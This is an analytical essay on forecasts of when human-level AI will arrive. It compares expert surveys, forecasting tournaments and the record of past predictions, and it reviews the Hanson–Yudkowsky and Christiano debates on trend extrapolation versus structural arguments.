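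A delay of a few years in recognizing AGI makes little difference to a forecast for 2100, but it matters more for the early dates. If the panel typically took three years to agree that AGI had arrived, a roughly 40% chance of agreement by 2050 would mean about the same chance of AGI by 2047.

### Tournaments and crowds

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a similar question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised them. Grace and colleagues list 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally. The test for AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed, whereas LEAP relied on a majority opinion. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI was about 20% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100.

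Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters gave roughly 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The two forecasts used different tests and many different forecasters, but the rapid progress between them seems to have doubled the probability for the middle of the century while adding very little for the end. One would expect this from people who already thought AGI was likely this century and learned mainly that it might come sooner.

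In January 2023, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, gave 2043 as its median year for the arrival of AGI. It made this forecast two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, though some websites that collect forecasts appear to date it to 2026. On Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit predictions, the median year fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, so its crowd probably contains more enthusiasts than a survey of all published researchers.

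The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which implies much faster progress than any of the large panels expect. As recently as August, according to Lifland and colleagues, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher could still be unable to do many other jobs, so the forecast doesn't directly contradict LEAP's 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two would be hard to reconcile, though, unless the remaining kinds of office work proved very difficult to automate. The small group has spent far more time on the question than most panellists, but its members work together and share a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

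Forecasts based on human judgement have generally been earlier than those from formal models. Grace and colleagues compare the two using a 2023 review, in which the judgement-based medians ran from 2039 to 2060 and the models' medians ran from 2052, for Cotra's biological anchors, to after 3000, for a model based on the rate of new insights. They suggest that the forecasters disagreed with the models' methods or inputs, or paid more attention to recent progress. Some of the forecasts also had different targets. If the forecasters were reacting to recent progress, moving a survey median earlier because AI has been improving quickly may count some of the same evidence twice.

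### Which forecasts exceed one half

The probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2100 is above one half in Müller and Bostrom's survey, in Zhang and colleagues' survey and in all three HLMI forecasts from AI Impacts between 2016 and 2023. It is also above one half in Adamczewski's combined forecast and in the forecasts of both LEAP groups, the tournament's superforecasters, Samotsvety and Metaculus. The exact dates depend on the format of the question, but the probability by 2100 exceeds one half in either format. Even the respondents who gave probabilities in 2023 reached 50% for HLMI around 2057.

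The HLMI figures, unlike LEAP's 80%, should be lowered to account for the disruptions that respondents had to ignore. A 75% probability of arrival by 2100 would fall to 50% only if respondents saw a one-in-three chance of a disruption that ruled out arrival altogether.

Only the three forecasts for the full automation of labour are below one half, and of these only the 2023 forecast rises above it by 2126, a century from now. If the question about occupations captured the researchers' considered opinion better than the question about tasks, then in 2023 they thought machines able to do every job would probably not exist by the end of this century.

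## How past forecasts turned out

The track record of earlier forecasts partly determines how much weight the surveys and panels deserve. In the 1950s and 1960s, several of the best-known AI researchers expected human-level machines far too soon. Over the past two years, by contrast, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Very few forecasts made decades ahead, about AI or anything else, are good enough to score.

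### The famous early failures

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. A few years later he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In 1988 Moravec gave a date of 2010 for human-level machine intelligence, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*.

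In a separate study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many to their original sources and concluded that people often exaggerate the hype in them. Simon's twenty-year forecast comes from a passage about which jobs would be left for people, whom he expected to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. The most extreme quotation, attributed to Minsky, predicts a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". It comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that also calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky vehemently denied having said it.

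In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good thought it "odds on" that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within the next hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. He was wrong about the date, but his hundred-year forecast runs until 2059.

Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Such machines had not arrived by 2022, so more than half of the respondents were too optimistic, but the largest group has not been wrong so far.

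### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a dataset of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the year to which a forecaster had given a 50% chance, or the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For a group of experts he used the median date, so a survey of dozens of people counted as one prediction. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

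The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, including 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. A popular explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that the researcher's career will be over before anyone can check the date. The data did not support a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

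Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explained the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the explanation. They had read one column as "expert or not", but it recorded how someone had reached the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", meaning an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Several people, including Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

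| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each contains few predictions. People who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest, which would be likely whether or not they knew more than others. The clustering remains in every group except the last.

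### Why the old record looks so bad

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed closely resembled the rest, and they suspected newer forecasts suffer from the same biases. AI Impacts treats the similarity of old and new predictions as weak evidence that new information has little effect on forecasts. That inference is reasonable, but the failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem.

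Human-level machines have not arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early. Forecasts that are too late can't be identified until the machines exist. Suppose the machines will arrive in 2050, and that forecasters in 1970 had spread their dates evenly from 1980 to 2120, so that half were too early and half too late. By 2012, 23% of the dates would have passed without success. Anyone checking the record then would have found only over-optimistic forecasts, even though the group as a whole was unbiased.

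The record is also skewed because bold forecasts by famous scientists get quoted for decades, while hardly anyone quotes the computer scientist who ticked "more than 50 years" in a 1972 survey. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect at all, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The usual story that researchers promise human-level AI every generation and fail to deliver it therefore describes the 1960s well but the next thirty years rather poorly.

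Still, some of the most capable people in the field made forecasts that were wrong by decades. They had mistakenly thought that chess captured the essence of intelligence.

### Underestimates since 2024

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He included forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, and found that almost everyone except the company leaders had expected slower progress.

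| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

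Todd made both benchmark forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel, and both were higher than most of the panel's. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred.

LEAP's time-horizon forecasts went out of date before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Todd had predicted six hours and thinks that is on track, although Huxiu's figure of 70 minutes for the more recent GPT-6 Astra suggests the measurement is very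 noisy.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes came about 28 years before the median forecast of 2054 in AI Impacts' latest survey, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Armstrong and Sotala had warned in 2012 that progress that depends on insight is much harder to date than progress that depends on steady work. They meant this as a reason for wider error bars, and in this case the solution came earlier than most had forecast.

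An easier mathematical target in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which for a single event is

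(*f* − *x*)²

where *f* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On the olympiad, 2.3% earns 0.95 and 8.6% earns 0.84, which are both terrible. The logarithmic score, −ln *f* for an event that happens, punishes confident mistakes more heavily and gives 3.8 and 2.5.

The experts did better on the olympiad question, but a single question is a poor test of a forecaster. The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its questions, which also covered climate, nuclear and biological risks, had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well across those 38 questions.

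Not everyone underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Most of the LEAP panel, by contrast, expected a FrontierMath score below 40.7% even at the end of 2026. Forecasts seem to depend a good deal on who makes them, even over a year or two.

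Todd blames his errors on two habits. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the faster one continued. He had also extended benchmark scores in a straight line. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved for a year can be about to rise quickly. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both habits, and his forecasts improved.

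### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders were the main exception in Todd's comparison, in that they were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, can be graded in more detail because it contains dated numbers. By the group's own assessment, events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development predicted for two years after publication would arrive after 27 to 34 months. This is a good result for such an extreme forecast, and Todd counts it among the most accurate. Its revenue forecast was even too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The public has paid AI less attention than predicted,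 and China has not carried out the predicted merger of its AI companies into a single national project.

The 70% to 90% figure depends on which measures the group includes and how it averages them, and the group was grading a scenario it wrote itself. The scenario described what the group thought was the single most likely course of events, but the group's median forecast was later. Events could therefore run behind the scenario and still arrive earlier than the median forecast.

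Researchers have also been too optimistic about some tasks and too pessimistic about others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the milestone forecasts from AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023.

| Milestone | Date researchers expected | What had happened by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | Done in 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Done in 2022 |
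| Beat the best human players of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | Not done |

Machines handled language and coding tasks years earlier than forecast, but at least one physical task fell behind its forecast. Most of the recent underestimates of progress in Todd's comparison also concern code and mathematics, so they are only weak evidence that forecasts underestimate progress in physical work too.

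Some forecasts are too vague to grade even after their deadline. In November 2023, Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years, and that deadline passed last month. Whether he was right depends on what "smartest" means, because AI has since solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve but still produces office work that Epoch AI would send back for revision.

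Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, even though many had misjudged the technology. A revenue rate of $100 billion a year is remarkable for two young companies, but it is only about a thousandth of world output. This record matters for forecasts of transformative AI but very little for forecasts of HLMI.

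### Forecasts over decades

Because tests of AI forecasts cover so few years, long-range forecasts on other subjects are worth examining. Individual examples can support either side. The population equation of von Foerster and colleagues failed, but a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for systematic evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found he could learn very little from it.

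Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might mean a chess computer or something that still doesn't exist. Forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Usually nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted, so there is no way to tell a hard forecast from an easy one. Forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it treated every statement as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

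The best-known technology forecasts to have been scored are a list of 100 technical innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Richard Albright evaluated them in 2002, as Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurd failure). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% were. The four best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation.

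Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely by 2000. If that means they gave each one a chance of about 92%, their average Brier score was 0.47, nearly twice as bad as answering 50% every time. They may have meant something weaker, but Muehlhauser thinks they really were that overconfident, because they also seem to have given chances of up to 83% to 25 innovations they listed as "less likely".

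Albright's method counted a forecast as a failure even if the innovation was merely late, since a rating of 3 meant that it might still happen. That is harsh for a question such as whether machines will match people by 2100, because a forecaster whose predicted date is 30 years too early may still be right about 2100.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The best evidence on 25-year forecasts comes from political forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about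 whether borders would change or regions would break away. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts of specialists in each subject with those of other well-informed people. They also compared both groups with a formula that always gave the true frequency of change as its forecast. The formula was hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

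| Subject | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons | True frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | True frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy declined with time but did not disappear. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a country becoming a nuclear power at 72% on average in cases where it did and 9% where it didn't. Expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

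This is a success for long-range forecasting, but a small one. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and whose causes are fairly well known, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. India had already tested a nuclear device in 1974, whereas human-level AI has no precedent.

Forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years mostly gave lower chances for later deadlines than a constant rate would imply, as if they had anchored on their first number. At a constant 10% per five years, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years and 79% over the 74 years to 2100. Someone who thinks carefully about the next five years of AI and then adjusts too little for the longer period could end up with a figure for 2100 that is much too low by their own reasoning.

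### From three years to seventy-four

Superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter questions than either of these, in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament where most forecasts reached one to six months ahead. In project data published by Open Philanthropy, they were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at a year. Extending that result to ten years, let alone to 2100, would be a guess.

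Evidence on AI accumulates slowly too. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and that only 69 of the 111 questions had resolved by July 2023. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 18 months that Todd examined are 2% of the time left until 2100. His misses are also less independent than they look, because misjudging whether one fast trend would continue made several forecasts wrong.

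A good record over three years may not show whose distant forecasts to prefer. In 1997 Tetlock asked the same people for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and within a hundred. For ten years, the nuclear specialists gave 5% and the others gave 13%. Nobody used one in that time, so the specialists scored better. For a hundred years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so favoring the more accurate group would have changed the forecast by only about a percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use tournament questions that resolve by 2030 to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks.

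Short-term results are more useful when two people disagree about 2100 for reasons that also affect the near future. Suppose one forecaster had given progress like that of 2025 and 2026 a 30% chance, and gives human-level machines by 2100 a 90% chance. A second forecaster's figures are 10% and 30%. Someone who trusted them equally would have started with a 60% forecast for 2100. The first forecaster thought the progress three times as likely, so their view now deserves three times the weight, and the combined forecast rises to 75%. But if the second forecaster's doubts are about robots or about judgement in unfamiliar situations, they might have thought the progress in mathematics and code just as likely as the first did. The combined forecast should then stay at 60%.

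Misjudging the speed of progress matters most for forecasts whose median falls after 2100. In 2023, the surveyed researchers' median year for HLMI was 2047. If progress turned out half as fast as they expected, that would move to about 2071, still before 2100. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, and progress at twice the expected speed would bring it forward to about 2070. The recent underestimates are therefore evidence mainly against the 2116 forecast, provided that faster progress in code and mathematics also means faster progress in the jobs that are hardest to automate.

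## Weighing trend fits against structural arguments

Extending recent AI trends can easily give a 90% probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2100, while considering only how long ambitious research has taken in the past gives about 17%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and too few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates to show which approach is more accurate. Choosing between them depends on when a pattern in past data is a better guide than reasoning about causes.

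In late 2008, on a shared blog, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued mainly about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later replies. Yudkowsky took up much the same question with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. All three also spent a lot of time on how to forecast something that has never happened, and those arguments apply equally to forecasting when human-level AI will arrive.

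### Growth transitions as a reference class

Hanson borrowed the terms "inside view" and "outside view" from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's work on risky decisions. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Used this way, the outside view is a reason to expect slow progress.

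Three years later, Hanson used it in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), taking past jumps between his growth modes, such as the start of farming and of industry, as a reference class. He argued that another jump was perhaps already overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century. He thought this a better starting point than any detailed story about AI, because errors accumulate quickly in detailed reasoning. He expected critics to explain why the next transition would be an exception, as people had once explained why the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies.

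Hanson's case is stronger in his IEEE Spectrum article, which adds a reason why such jumps are rare. Even a very large improvement in one part of a large system usually improves the whole only a little. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve very smoothly, and no single technology visibly changed its growth between 1950 and 2003. An innovation that did change the growth rate would have to affect nearly everything at once. A substitute for human labour is the obvious candidate, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson's full argument is therefore partly structural, because it uses the growth record to suggest that a jump may come and economic theory to suggest what could cause it.

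### Similarities without shared causes

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had assumed most of his conclusion when he chose what to group together. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he wrote that to call brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all by the name "singularity" is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He distinguished groups based on resemblance from groups based on causes. Someone who has seen people die after drinking hemlock can predict that Socrates will die too. A chemist who knows how the poison acts on the junction between nerve and muscle could predict the death without having seen any poisonings, and can also say which differences between Socrates and the earlier victims matter.

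Yudkowsky accepted that outside views often work, and in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he tried to explain when. In one experiment, people who described exactly where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they usually finished. In such cases the forecaster has many past examples that resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and the same causes probably operate every time. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws. Hanson, by contrast, had three or four transitions, separated by up to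 hundreds of millions of years, which differ from one another almost as much as they differ from AI.

With so few cases, forecasters can choose among reference classes that give opposite answers, and Yudkowsky called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped belief in a coming singularity with other beliefs that a new world is about to begin, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson preferred to compare it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design began to supplement evolution. Anyone who had expected things to go on much as before would have been badly wrong both times. The past data can't settle which class is correct before the event, even though whoever turns out to be right could later say that AI had belonged in their class all along.

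Yudkowsky instead offered the "weak inside view", in which a forecaster reasons from causes but trusts the reasoning only for rough conclusions, such as the direction of a change. His main example was Moore's law. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the steady improvement in chips. If machines that thought a million times faster took over the engineering, chips should improve faster, and extending the old trend line would mean assuming that the pace stays the same after its cause has changed. Yudkowsky would not say how much faster chips would improve, because that depends on how hard the remaining problems are. In 2008 he was happy to see the line extended to 2015, since much the same kind of engineers would be doing the work.

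Readers raised two good objections at the time. The first was that a prediction without a date can hardly be proved wrong. Yudkowsky replied honestly that he couldn't make up numbers, but this means the weak inside view alone can't supply a probability for 2100. The second was that computers already did much of the work of designing computers. By his reasoning, this should have accelerated progress, but the doubling time had not shortened because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. People understood this only afterwards, and those who had simply extended the graph had forecast well.

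That second objection is probably the best argument for trend extrapolation in general. A trend line reflects the combined effect of all the causes, including those that nobody has thought of. Someone who reasons from one cause can be right about it and still get the forecast wrong because another cause cancels it out.

### Abstractions with a record

Hanson denied that he was relying on surface features. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he pointed out that which features count as superficial depends on the question. A hammer's texture and colour are irrelevant to the effort of carrying it in a toolbox, but they matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration. All reasoning leaves out some details, so forecasters should ask which simplifications have proved useful for their purpose. Hanson took his from the study of economic growth. He said thousands of researchers had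 tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky's main concepts, such as "optimization" and "self-improvement", had no comparable record.

Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's kind of argument on a past case. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed a loop in which his team would build computer tools and use them to build better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if a head start in self-improving tools were enough to overtake everyone else, this group should have done it. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the loop had been too weak, because Engelbart's tools improved his engineers' work but not their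 minds. The case counts against the general claim that tools that improve tools lead to a takeover, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could do all of the engineers' work.

Hanson later took a more modest position in *Foom Debate, Again*. He denied that any hidden law requires growth transitions to have the same causes or to arrive on schedule, and claimed only that they provide a "useful if weak data-driven prior". Many dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but growth has suddenly sped up and stayed faster only three times. Without a particular reason to think otherwise, one more factor, even an important one, is therefore unlikely to cause a fourth jump.

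Yudkowsky has the better case on which evidence to use, because three transitions are too few to date a fourth. Hanson more or less concedes this with the word "weak". But he is right to hold causal arguments to a stricter standard, since anyone can invent a mechanism and very few have been tested. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, so it is more useful to ask how well a forecast's concepts have been tested than which view it represents.

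Economists have tested the growth literature's concepts on economies run by people, and these concepts can help predict what would happen once machines did the work. But they are of little use for predicting whether engineers can build the machines, and this limitation matters more for forecasting an arrival date than it did in the original debate.

### Smooth in hindsight

In 2021, Christiano held that AI would keep improving fairly smoothly, so that before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, someone would have built a slightly less powerful one. He therefore predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

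Yudkowsky replied that people can nearly always find a smooth path after the event. The first nuclear reactor is an example. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which can split more atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the one before, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.001 times the size, the reaction grows exponentially. Engineers moved smoothly from one figure to the other, so someone who predicted that a nearly working reactor would come first would have been right, but its arrival would have given them only about an hour's notice. Yudkowsky thought human evolution was similar, because chimpanzees' brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees came nowhere near reaching the Moon.

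The two agreed that an AI able to improve itself enormously in two hours would come after one that needed two years. They disagreed about whether the slower AI would come more than two years earlier. A claim that progress will be smooth helps a forecast only if it specifies the time between such systems.

Christiano explained when trends should be smooth, which makes his argument better than the bare claim that they are. Large jumps mostly happen in fields where few people have been trying. In 2021 he pointed out that very little effort had gone into computer Go before DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional in 2016. Where success is worth a lot of money, competitors have usually made the easy gains already, and further progress comes in small steps. Trains, aeroplanes, solar panels and computers fit this pattern, and nuclear weapons were the most extreme exception he could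 think of. Two AI companies now earn $100 billion a year between them, so AI has become a crowded field by this standard, which is a reason to expect steadier trends than in 2015.

Go also shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. Before AlphaGo existed, researchers had published a trend in which programs gained about one stone of handicap a year. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's later versions were five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky worried that someone could keep changing the measure in hindsight until the jump looked predictable. Christiano then recalculated using Elo ratings, which are based on game results. The best version was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, or 16 years of progress at the old rate of 200 points a year, and he settled on roughly ten years ahead. He had fixed the trend in advance but not the unit or the corrections, and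 these nearly doubled his estimate of the jump during one conversation.

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for predictions that would distinguish their views early enough to matter, and they found very few. The only firm prediction was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's success that July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

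Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had put the probability that AI would succeed at 16% and Christiano had put it at 8%. If AI had failed, Christiano's view would have deserved about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's (92/84). Christiano endorsed this kind of reweighting in general but thought it would be reasonable to update less here, since each had spent only a few hours on the question. He had also said in advance that the result would provide little evidence about trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

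Afterwards the result looked much less surprising. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that AI systems had already reached this level, since Google's model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad by May 2025. But that was only two months before the gold medal and more than three years after the bet. A trend that becomes clear only a few months before an event doesn't help anyone forecasting it years ahead.

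### Testing a trend

The disputes suggest four tests for any forecast that extends a trend. The time-horizon trend tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It is a good example because many forecasts now depend on it.

**Is the cause known, and will it last?** The doomsday equation for population had a plausible cause, which stopped operating when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. The time horizon grows because companies spend more on training, researchers find better algorithms, and developers train models on tasks that a computer can check. Growth in spending will probably slow after about 2030. By this test, the trend is therefore a reasonably good basis for forecasts a few years ahead but a poor one for forecasts several decades ahead.

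A trend is stronger evidence when the measure was chosen before anyone saw the data. METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019, so the straight line through the early models is weaker evidence than it looks. Later models provide a fair test. The horizon was about one hour in February 2025, and the predicted doubling every seven months would have brought it to 3.3 hours a year later. METR measured about 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval that started at 5.3 hours. Growth remained exponential but was much faster than predicted.

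The reliability of a trend forecast depends partly on how long the forecast is compared with the record. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for the variance of a trend forecast, *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*), *t* is the length of the forecast and *m* is the length of the record. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the slope, so the slope contributes more uncertainty once the forecast is longer than the record. The time-horizon record covers about seven years, so forecasts based on it reach that point in the early 2030s. A forecast to 2100 extends more than ten times the length of the record.

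**Is the threshold known?** It isn't, and a machine could complete very long software projects and still be unable to do other jobs.

The trend is thus a fairly good guide to software work over the next few years but a poor one to the 2080s. It still affects the probability of arrival by 2100, because that probability includes early arrivals, such as one in 2032. If the trend has a 40% chance of continuing to human level, and the 17% base rate applies otherwise, the probability of arrival by 2100 is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17, or about 50%.

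### Testing a structural argument

A structural argument needs to rule something out, because no outcome can support an argument that fits all of them. It also has to produce a number, or at least a limit, before anyone can use it to estimate a probability. Many respectable arguments meet only one of these requirements. The existence of the brain rules out the claim that no physical system can be intelligent, but it doesn't provide a date for machine intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument about faster engineers rules out slow progress after machines take over the engineering, which he said he would be "downright indignant" to see, but it rules out almost nothing before then.

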